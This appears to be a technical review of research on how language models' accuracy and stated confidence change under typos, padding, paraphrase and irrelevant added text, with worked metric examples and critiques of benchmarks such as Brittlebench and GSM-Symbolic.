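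$$V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - \bar p)^2, \qquad V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1 - p_i)$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between the questions' average scores, so it is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance in scores across the versions of each question, averaged over questions. An example with an invented model and four questions, each in four versions, shows the calculation.

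| Question | Original | Typing errors | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.109, which is $V_{\text{prompt}}$. The variance of the four row averages is 0.137, which is $V_{\text{item}}$. The two add up to 0.246, the variance of all sixteen entries. The brittleness score is the share of that total that comes from the versions, here 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%.

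This score picks up flips that cancel out in the average. Suppose a model is tested on only two questions, with the rows 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0. Its accuracy is 50% in every version, so comparing averages would show no effect of wording, even though its brittleness score is 100%.

Romanou and colleagues found that changes in wording and format accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. A very accurate model can have a high share even if very few of its answers change. For example, if it answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the last one correctly in half of the versions, its accuracy is 99.5% but its brittleness score is about 50%.

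Guessing also raises the score. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the changes. The team attributes this to models having become equally competent on these benchmarks, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and a weak model with no preference between the options could switch answers whenever the wording changed.

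The prompt component also includes ordinary randomness in the output, because the team ran each version once. The team therefore calls this component an upper bound on the effect of the changes. Claude ran at temperature zero, which removes most of that randomness.

### Checking half-mistyped questions

The default edits in Brittlebench are heavy enough that some questions could become unanswerable. The typing-error generator selects each word with a probability of 50%, and the tools that split or merge words use 30%. Another edit inserts one to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten.

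Three experts compared original and edited questions for the four riskiest changes: typing errors, deleted function words (such as "of" and "to"), merged words and split words. They judged whether each edited question kept the information needed for the same answer. GPT-5, using medium reasoning, then judged 2,400 pairs and found that all but five (99.8%) kept it. It agreed with the experts in 94% of cases. In the failures, the edit damaged words that the question's logic depended on, such as "greater than".

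However, the judges saw the original next to the edited version, and a garbled word is easier to read when the correct one is beside it. The check supports the claim that the edited version still contained the information, but it is weaker evidence that a person who saw only the edited question would have answered it as well as the original.

GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which would be a poor check on its own. Three human annotators also rated them, and about 98% of ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

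### Losses by type of change

The table shows the loss in percentage points under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples. "Added framing" means a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement of the question.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Added framing | Paraphrase |
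|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0 |
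| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0 |

The two Llama 3.1 models have zeros because all three kinds of paraphrase raised their accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. The word-level group contains six changes and the others three each, so taking the worst change in each group makes a larger figure more likely for word-level noise. Even so, Claude's results for noise and paraphrase are far apart. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval was 4.2 to 10.1 points for noise and 0 to 1.5 for paraphrase.

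The effect of word-level noise depends on the type of noise and the model. Runs of extra spaces affected Claude most, with a loss of 6.49 points, compared with 4.28 for typing errors and 1.90 for split words. Qwen3-32B lost only 1.47 points to the extra spaces but 7.54 to typing errors. Adding a space on either side of each punctuation mark barely affected either model.

GPT-5's row is harder to interpret. The team ran it with minimal reasoning, which many evaluators choose to save computation, so the row doesn't show how the model performs with more reasoning. It also lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under changes as different as a paraphrase, an added persona and spaces around punctuation, while padding made almost no difference. Such similar losses suggest that something besides the individual edits contributed to them. The interval for its paraphrase result is also very wide, from 0.7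 to 12.4 points.

The models differ more clearly on padding than on any other group of changes. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.47 points but Claude's by only 1.87, and adding blank lines or spaces slightly raised Claude's. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that changes to casing, spacing and separators in a prompt could greatly affect performance. Brittlebench suggests that this sensitivity persists in newer open models and is much smaller, at least for padding, in the two commercial ones.

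These changes also affect comparisons between models. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but one swap between two models with similar scores is enough to count. With six models, such a swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, close to the effect of one swap, while blank lines reordered the models substantially, with an average of 0.63.

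Real prompts often contain several flaws at once. In tests of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs of changes cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. The order in which the two changes were applied also affected accuracy.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Some of the lowest scores in Brittlebench are probably due to many outputs in which the scoring software couldn't find an answer. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.13% to 10.67%. A model that misunderstood the questions and guessed would still score 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options.

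Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found a scoring failure of this kind in their own test of small open models, reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. One prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, but the scoring software read only the first character of the reply, often the "T" of "The" or the "L" of "Let". As a result, average accuracy for five models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, appeared to fall from 80% to 14%.

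Rescoring the same replies by searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought average accuracy back up to 76%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of the existing reasoning and having the model choose a single letter gave 81%. The scoring therefore caused almost all of the apparent collapse in accuracy.

Programming tasks can fail for a related reason. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, word-level noise reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92%. The model copied the split words into its code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the code would not run even when its logic was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, padding reduced the same model's score from 65% to 20%. Romanou and colleagues saw no obvious corruption there and attributed the drop to unstable reasoning, but rescoring the answers as Karmakar and Chatterjee did would be better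 evidence.

All of these failures lower accuracy, but some are riskier for users than others. A user can see that a reply contains no answer or that a program won't run. A well-formatted but wrong "75" in reply to the train question is more dangerous because the user may act on it. A table of accuracies doesn't distinguish these visible failures from plausible wrong answers.

### Reasoning before answering

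Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5 answer questions from the six multiple-choice benchmarks when the questions contain typing errors, deleted function words or extra spaces.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original questions | Changed questions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

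Out of 83,870 answers, reasoning corrected 3,413 and spoiled 1,454, so it clearly helped accuracy. But it reduced the accuracy lost to the input changes by only 0.41 points, about a seventh. This reduction was statistically significant but too small to count as a defence.

The team's explanation is that noise damages the reasoning as well. GPT-5 graded the written reasoning out of 100, without seeing the final answer, and its grades were two to three points lower for changed questions. Reasoning with higher grades was more often followed by a right answer. This fits the explanation, but difficult questions could also produce both poor reasoning and wrong answers.

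Claude's accuracy is much higher here than the 78.64% in the main results. This test left out questions for which the software couldn't extract an answer, which may explain part of the difference. If so, part of Claude's loss in the main results came from replies the software couldn't read. The test also covers only one model and one way of prompting it, and it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done with its full reasoning.

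### Why results on paraphrase differ

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (preprint, February 2026) appears to contradict Brittlebench. It covers lexical and syntactic changes for 23 models on MMLU, the reading test SQuAD and the medical benchmark AMEGA. Lexical changes significantly reduced performance for nearly all models on all three benchmarks. Syntactic changes caused smaller losses, but these were often significant too. In Brittlebench, when the prompt had no worked examples, neither kind of paraphrase lowered the score of any model except GPT-5 by more than 1.2 points. With worked examples, some open models lost more, up to 4.25 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

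Much of the conflict may come from comparing significance with size. On MMLU, the preprint reports $p < 0.001$ for 22 of the 23 models, using McNemar's test. This test counts only answers that flip. If $b$ right answers become wrong and $c$ wrong ones become right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. Suppose paraphrasing them turns 420 right answers wrong and corrects 280 wrong ones. The net loss is 140 answers, or one percentage point, and McNemar's test statistic is 28, above the 10.8 needed for $p < 0.001$. The effect is therefore highly significant but as small as most of those in Brittlebench, even though 700 answers changed.

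The effect probably also depends on whether a person or a language model wrote the paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in Brittlebench, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may standardise a question and so make it easier, which would also explain why two models improved. Romanou and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found consistent losses when people wrote the alternative instructions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues reworded the instructions rather than the questions and tested older models. Giving the same models human and machine paraphrases of the same questions would show whether the writer matters.

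"Lexical change" can also mean different kinds of edits. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) examines polite, toxic and random changes of wording. Polite changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-nano by 2.23% and of the small open model Gemma-2-2B by 18.64%. Random changes lowered it by 6.87% and 35.68%, respectively. These losses are relative to the original accuracy, so the figures are larger than they would be in percentage points. Even allowing for that, Gemma's losses are much larger than those from the model-written paraphrases in Brittlebench.

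Paraphrasing by a capable model therefore usually seems to do little harm to average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The evidence doesn't show that the same is true of whatever a person might type, and it gives even less reason to assume so for word substitutions that an attacker has searched for.

### Stated confidence under five prompts

These accuracy results don't show whether a model becomes less confident when its answer goes wrong. Romanou and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right, partly because not all models return token probabilities. The ideal experiment would compare a model's confidence with and without a typing error on each question where the error turns a right answer into a wrong one.

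Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using 500 questions for each combination of model, benchmark and prompt. Of the five prompts, one was a paraphrase, one reordered the instruction, one included three worked examples, one changed the output format and one only implied the task. They then asked each model for the probability that its answer was right.

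The results for five instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, were very poor.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

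The models were right less than a third of the time, but their verbal confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, which implies an average stated probability of roughly 85% to 98%. Token probabilities matched accuracy much better, especially for Llama and Mistral. The models spread their probability over several options but still stated high confidence in their answers.

This overconfidence appeared under every prompt that produced enough readable confidence values, so it doesn't depend on one unlucky wording, but it did depend on the questions. On the four easier benchmarks, verbal confidence was often as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better. High stated confidence is less of a problem when most answers are right. The published results are averages, so they can't show whether confidence dropped on the questions that the model got wrong because of a new prompt.

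With the paraphrased prompt, almost none of Mistral-7B's replies on three benchmarks contained a usable confidence score (0.2% on one of them). With the other prompts, most of its tests passed the team's threshold of 80% readable replies. A system that relies on verbal confidence could lose it after a minor edit to its prompt.

Even the token-based figures depend on whether one divides an answer's probability by the total for all valid answers, which papers often don't state. Suppose the letter "B" has a probability of 0.06 as the first token, the other valid letters have 0.02 between them, and words such as "The" have the rest. The confidence in B is 0.06 without the division and 0.75 with it. Switching between these definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average. For Mistral-7B on one sentiment task, ECE changed from 0.891 to 0.066.

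The team also measured how much accuracy varied across four of the prompts, excluding the one that changed the output format. Model size predicted robustness poorly in this range. On the sentiment benchmark SST-2, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, varied by 8.4 points between its best and worst prompts, compared with 50 points for Mistral-7B. Across ten models, the correlation between size and variation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

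The largest difference, 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, is probably another problem with reading the output, since it implies an accuracy of at most 8.4% with one prompt on a task with only two labels.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues examined the confidence estimates directly, scoring five methods on three properties across nine models. They reworded only the instructions, so their results show how confidence responds to the wording of a request but reveal little about typing errors.

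Robustness asks whether confidence in the same answer stays put when the prompt changes. If $c_{ij}$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under prompt $j$, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}_j(c_{ij})$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Stability uses the same formula with the prompt fixed, and takes the standard deviation over sampled answers that mean the same thing, such as "95" and "95 minutes". The ideal value is 1 for both.

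Sensitivity is the measure on which verbal confidence did so badly when sampled answers changed their meaning. For each question, let $\Delta_{\text{diff}}$ be the average gap in confidence between answers in the largest group and those in the smallest, and $\Delta_{\text{same}}$ the average gap within the largest group. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\Delta_{\text{diff},i} - \Delta_{\text{same},i}\bigr|$$

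Suppose a model answers the train question with "95" at a confidence of 0.90, "95 minutes" at 0.88 and "75" at 0.60. The average gap between the groups is 0.29. Within the larger group it is 0.01, because the formula also pairs each answer with itself. Sensitivity is therefore 0.28 and stability is 0.99. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap, sensitivity would be just as high if the model had raised its confidence for the wrong answer, so sensitivity has to be read with a measure of correctness such as AUROC.

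The table gives averages over the nine models for each of the five methods. Platt scaling passes the token probability through a curve whose two constants are fitted to answers known to be right or wrong. The trained classifier is a separate small language model that reads the question and answer and predicts whether the answer is right.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Brier | AUROC |
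|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| Platt scaling | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| P(True) | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Trained classifier | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.754 |
| Random numbers | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.337 | 0.489 |

No method is best on every measure. The trained classifier has the best Brier score and robustness, but it responds less to a change of meaning than random numbers do. P(True) responds most to a change of meaning and ranks answers best, but its value changes more with the wording of the prompt. Random numbers score 0.73 on robustness, so a score of 0.90 is not very close to perfect.

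Platt scaling's high robustness comes mostly from compressing all confidences into a narrow range, so they change less when the prompt is reworded, but also when the answer changes. Compared with raw token probability, it reduced variation across prompts from 0.084 to 0.016, a factor of about five, and sensitivity to changes in the answer by a factor of about four.

Verbal confidence has the lowest robustness of the five methods, but the comparison is slightly unfair because Xia and colleagues tested it differently. They varied the request for confidence, including its numerical scale, whereas for the other four methods they varied the instruction to answer. Verbal confidence's low sensitivity to a change of answer is the more serious fault. In one example, GPT-4o's verbal confidence was 0.90 for three forms of the answer "ovary" and 0.95 for "Fallopian". Token probability had the opposite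 fault, ranging from 0.44 to 0.80 across the three forms of "ovary".

The scores for verbal confidence also varied most between models. Its robustness was 0.945 for GPT-4o but 0.751 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, barely above the score for random numbers. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.013 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model to 0.150 for Llama-3.3-70B.

High robustness is only good if the confidence was reasonable to begin with. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model wrongly named Nicole Scherzinger as the winner of season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. Its stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 across the seven wordings of the request, for a robustness of 0.93. P(True) had a lower robustness, 0.85, but its value never rose above 0.50. A user who accepts answers at a confidence of 0.8 or higher would have accepted the wrong name under all seven wordings but under none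 of the P(True) prompts.

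## Irrelevant text

Text added to a question is irrelevant if it changes neither the correct answer nor the evidence for that answer. A sentence can be irrelevant to one question and essential to another. Here are five sentences someone might add to the question about the train that leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:15.

| Added sentence | Correct answer | Irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant car closes 20 minutes before arrival. | 95 minutes | Yes |
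| Clocks at the destination are one hour ahead. | 35 minutes | No, it changes the answer |
| The timetable lists this as a 95-minute journey. | 95 minutes | No, it adds evidence |
| Could the answer be around 75? | 95 minutes | No, it suggests an answer |
| The train stands at a station for 20 minutes on the way. | 95 minutes, or 75 in motion | Unclear |

A model that answers 75 because the question mentions a restaurant car has made a mistake. If it answers 75 because the question mentions a stop at the station, it may have read the question reasonably, and the fault lies with whoever added that sentence. A guess from the person asking is also evidence, even if it is weak and wrong, so a test that includes such guesses measures how readily the model agrees with users as well as how easily it is distracted.

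"Distractor" can also mean a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and some methods add distractors on purpose to adjust a model's confidence.

### A clause with a number in it

The definition is hardest to apply when the added text contains a number and looks relevant. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

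The clause meets the definition of irrelevant text because a small kiwi is still a kiwi and the question asks for all of them. One could defend 185 on the grounds that people usually have a reason for mentioning a detail, but that defence is weak here.

Another question from the same test is much less clear: how much more do ten loaves at \$9 cost than ten muffins at \$3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins"? The intended answer is \$60, but both o1-mini and the larger o1-preview removed the donated items first and answered \$39. A careful person might do the same, since the word "if" suggests that the donation is supposed to matter. Any test of this kind has to separate clearly irrelevant details, like the one in the kiwi question, from ambiguous ones like this, or its error rate will include reasonable answers.

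### School arithmetic with an extra sentence

Research on irrelevant text is older than today's language models. In 2017, Jia and Liang found that adding distracting sentences to reading passages had a large effect on the question-answering systems of the time. Later researchers reduced the problem by training the systems differently.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the final question of each. For example, they might add "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day" to a problem about buying tickets for fairground rides.

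The team built these sentences from templates and varied three things: whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it named someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution. This gave 58,052 problems. They checked by hand that the sentences did not affect the solutions.

The tests used two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Of the problems that each model solved in their original form, it solved at most 18% consistently across all types of added sentence. This measure is strict because a model that fails one version of a problem loses the whole problem. If a problem has 40 versions and a model has a 95% chance of solving each, independently of the others, it will solve all 40 only 13% of the time. So most problems had at least one added sentence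 that caused an error, but a typical added sentence may not have.

Overlap in wording between the added sentence and the problem affected accuracy, but the size of the number in it made no notable difference. Accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, and when the worked example in the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence.

Taking a majority vote over 20 samples also helped. At least one of the 20 was correct for up to 99.7% of the problems. The samples were very rarely all wrong, so comparing them would have revealed at least a little doubt in nearly every case.

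### The added-clause test and its rerun

Mirzadeh and colleagues, at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers. They then added clauses like the one about the small kiwis and tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without the clause | Accuracy with the clause | Loss in points |
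|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The team thinks the errors occur because models match a problem to patterns from training and turn statements into operations, for example multiplying whenever they encounter a discount. This is a version of the claim that errors come from superficial cues. If a cue triggered the same wrong operation on every run, agreement between samples would not reveal the error, but the team didn't measure confidence.

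Worked examples did not help much. When the team replaced the standard examples with eight problems that each contained an irrelevant clause and a solution that ignored it, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Shi and colleagues had found that such examples helped, perhaps because a sentence about a neighbour's bus journey is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a clause about the objects the model has to count.

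*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its added clauses, so the rerun used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of these as truly irrelevant and the rest as ambiguous or relevant, although Claude had been instructed to write unambiguous clauses.

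One clause that passed described a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, but the question involved fewer than 50. One that failed described three of a player's baskets as "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes his score.

With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. With only the 117, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the rerun used the 2024 version that was current when the original paper came out. Its loss must therefore have nearly disappeared because of the choice of clauses, since the model doesn't reflect any progress made after 2024.

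This result isn't conclusive. With 117 questions, each is worth 0.85 points, so a real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The filter may also remove too much, since a clause that confuses GPT-5.5 probably confuses other models too. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero, which makes the result more convincing. But the two judges agreed only weakly about which clauses to keep (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

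Ambiguity probably caused much of GPT-4o's original loss, though nobody can say how much without Apple's clauses. The rerun suggests that capable models now handle plainly irrelevant clauses in school arithmetic well. It provides little evidence about the small open models with the largest losses, because it did not include them.

If an ambiguous clause gives a question two sensible readings, a model should report lower confidence in either answer or point out the ambiguity. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model did either.

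### Unrelated sentences and reasoning models

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to the end of any math problem. Because searching on a reasoning model is slow and expensive, they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning, and then tested the sentences they found on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

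The test began with 1,618 problems that V3 had solved. GPT-4o rewrote each problem up to 20 times by adding text before or after it, until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 problems (35%), and 114 of those altered problems also led R1 to a wrong answer. The added text was meant to leave the problem intact, but when the team read through the 114, only 60% still had their original meaning.

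From the remaining cases, they picked three sentences that did not depend on the problem and added each to 225 new problems. The table shows the resulting error rate as a multiple of the model's ordinary error rate.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-distilled Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments. | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives. | 1.0 | 1.24 |
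| Could the answer possibly be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper is best known for the sentence about cats, which had no effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's error rate by about a quarter. The paper's own results therefore don't support the claim in its abstract that the sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. The question about 175 had the largest effect on R1, but it suggests an answer, so it isn't irrelevant text.

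R1's combined error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but this threefold increase is poor evidence that the added sentences had an effect. The combined rate counts an error if the model failed with any of the three sentences, which gives it three chances to fail. If the chance of an error in a single run is 1.5%, three independent runs without any added sentence would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the distilled model gives 8.2%, and the team reported 8.0%. Real errors are not independent, since a model is likely to fail repeatedly on a hard problem, so the sentences may still have had an effect.

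The added sentences also appear to have made answers longer. With one of them in the prompt, 16.2% of R1's answers were more than twice as long as its answers to the original problems, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Some of these would probably have been longer anyway, because answer length varies from run to run.

### Ten thousand tokens of pseudo-words

These tests all report average accuracy or error rates, which can hide changes in both directions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) designed the study in *The Illusion of Robustness* around this problem. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm", and removed any that were common in English. They used the rest to build ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each, which they placed before the question as a separate message. Random letters can't contain evidence about the answer,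 so there is little room for a dispute like the one over the muffins.

They tested eight models on four sets of questions: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others. Each model answered every question 20 times with no added context and twice after each of the ten contexts. The models ran without reasoning, or with the least reasoning they allowed.

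Let $s_{i0}$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly on its own, and $s_{ij}$ its chance after context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the average change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Instability is the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, regardless of direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the $K$% of questions that the context harms most. If $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the most negative change, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next, and so on, then

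$$\text{WTD}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}, \qquad m = \left\lceil \frac{K}{100}\,N \right\rceil$$

The study used $K = 10$. An invented example with five questions shows how gains and losses cancel.

| Question | Chance of a right answer alone | Chance with pseudo-words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
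| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |

Average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.24. With $K = 20$, the worst tail contains only question 2, so worst-tail degradation is 0.60. The stable average would badly mislead a user who relied on the model for questions like that one.

Instability can still miss some changes, because $\Delta_i$ is itself an average. If five contexts raise the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points and the other five lower it by 30, that question contributes nothing to instability.

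### Correcting for sampling noise

Both measures would be above zero even if the contexts had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without the pseudo-words, its measured success rates in two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, by chance. Instability includes that difference, and worst-tail degradation is based on the questions where the success rate happened to fall the most.

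Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise from the answers given without any context. For each question, they drew random samples from those answers and treated some as the baseline and others as if they had followed a context, so any change they measured was noise. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average change from the observed scores. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, subtracting the estimated noise of 2.2 points reduced the observed instability from 4.6% to 2.4%.

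The subtraction isn't exact, because noise adds less to a score when there is a real change than when there is none. The team also calculated worst-tail degradation by choosing the worst questions from half of the runs and measuring the loss on the other half. This gave a higher value than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, it gave 12.0%, compared with 10.0% by subtraction. The figures corrected by subtraction are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

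### Stable averages, unstable answers

The table gives the range of average changes over the four datasets, and the highest corrected value of each measure.

| Model | Average change in accuracy, points | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| gpt-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
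| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | −1.1 to +0.6 | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, lowest effort | −2.1 to −0.2 | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, lowest effort | −2.0 to +8.5 | 13.6% | 34.4% |

For most models, the average change was close to zero, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA and the Gemini model gained 8.5 on GPQA. An average can also hide large changes on some questions. The clearest example is Mistral-Large-3, which lost only 3.0 points on GPQA overall but 53.2 points on the worst tenth of the questions. Across the models, the most improved and most degraded tenths of MMLU-Pro together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

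Of the six models without reasoning, gpt-5.5 was the most stable. Low instability can also result from low accuracy, since a model that is nearly always wrong has few correct answers to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an instability of 1.0%, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with. By contrast, gpt-5.5 answered 50.0% of SimpleQA correctly, with an instability of 2.4%.

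The team had gpt-5.5 classify the errors of gpt-5.4 on questions where accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. In one, the model worked out that 22 / 2 is 11 and then added 9 to get 19. Without the pseudo-words, it also started its reply with "19" but corrected itself to 20 while explaining the steps. On SimpleQA, 96% of the new errors were false facts.

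### Which questions change

The models did not all degrade on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and the tenths of questions on which two models degraded most overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict.

Noise can't explain these changes. When the team split a model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so each model had its own fairly consistent set of affected questions. Ambiguity doesn't explain the changes either. Three language models marked which questions were ambiguous or incomplete, but their marks barely correlated with the size or direction of gpt-5.4's changes. A developer therefore can't find the risky questions by reading them or by testing a different model.

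The model's uncertainty on the original question was more informative. The team measured it as $s_{i0}(1 - s_{i0})$, which is highest when the model is right half the time. Its rank correlation with the squared change was 0.66 in the raw data. Most of this correlation was probably an artefact, because the same 20 runs determined both the uncertainty and the change. Questions with accuracy near 50% have the noisiest measurements, so they tend to show large changes by chance.

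With separate runs for each quantity, the correlation fell to 0.21. The team estimates that noise limits it to about 0.43 at most, so the relationship is real but modest. Uncertainty barely predicted whether the change would be for better or worse.

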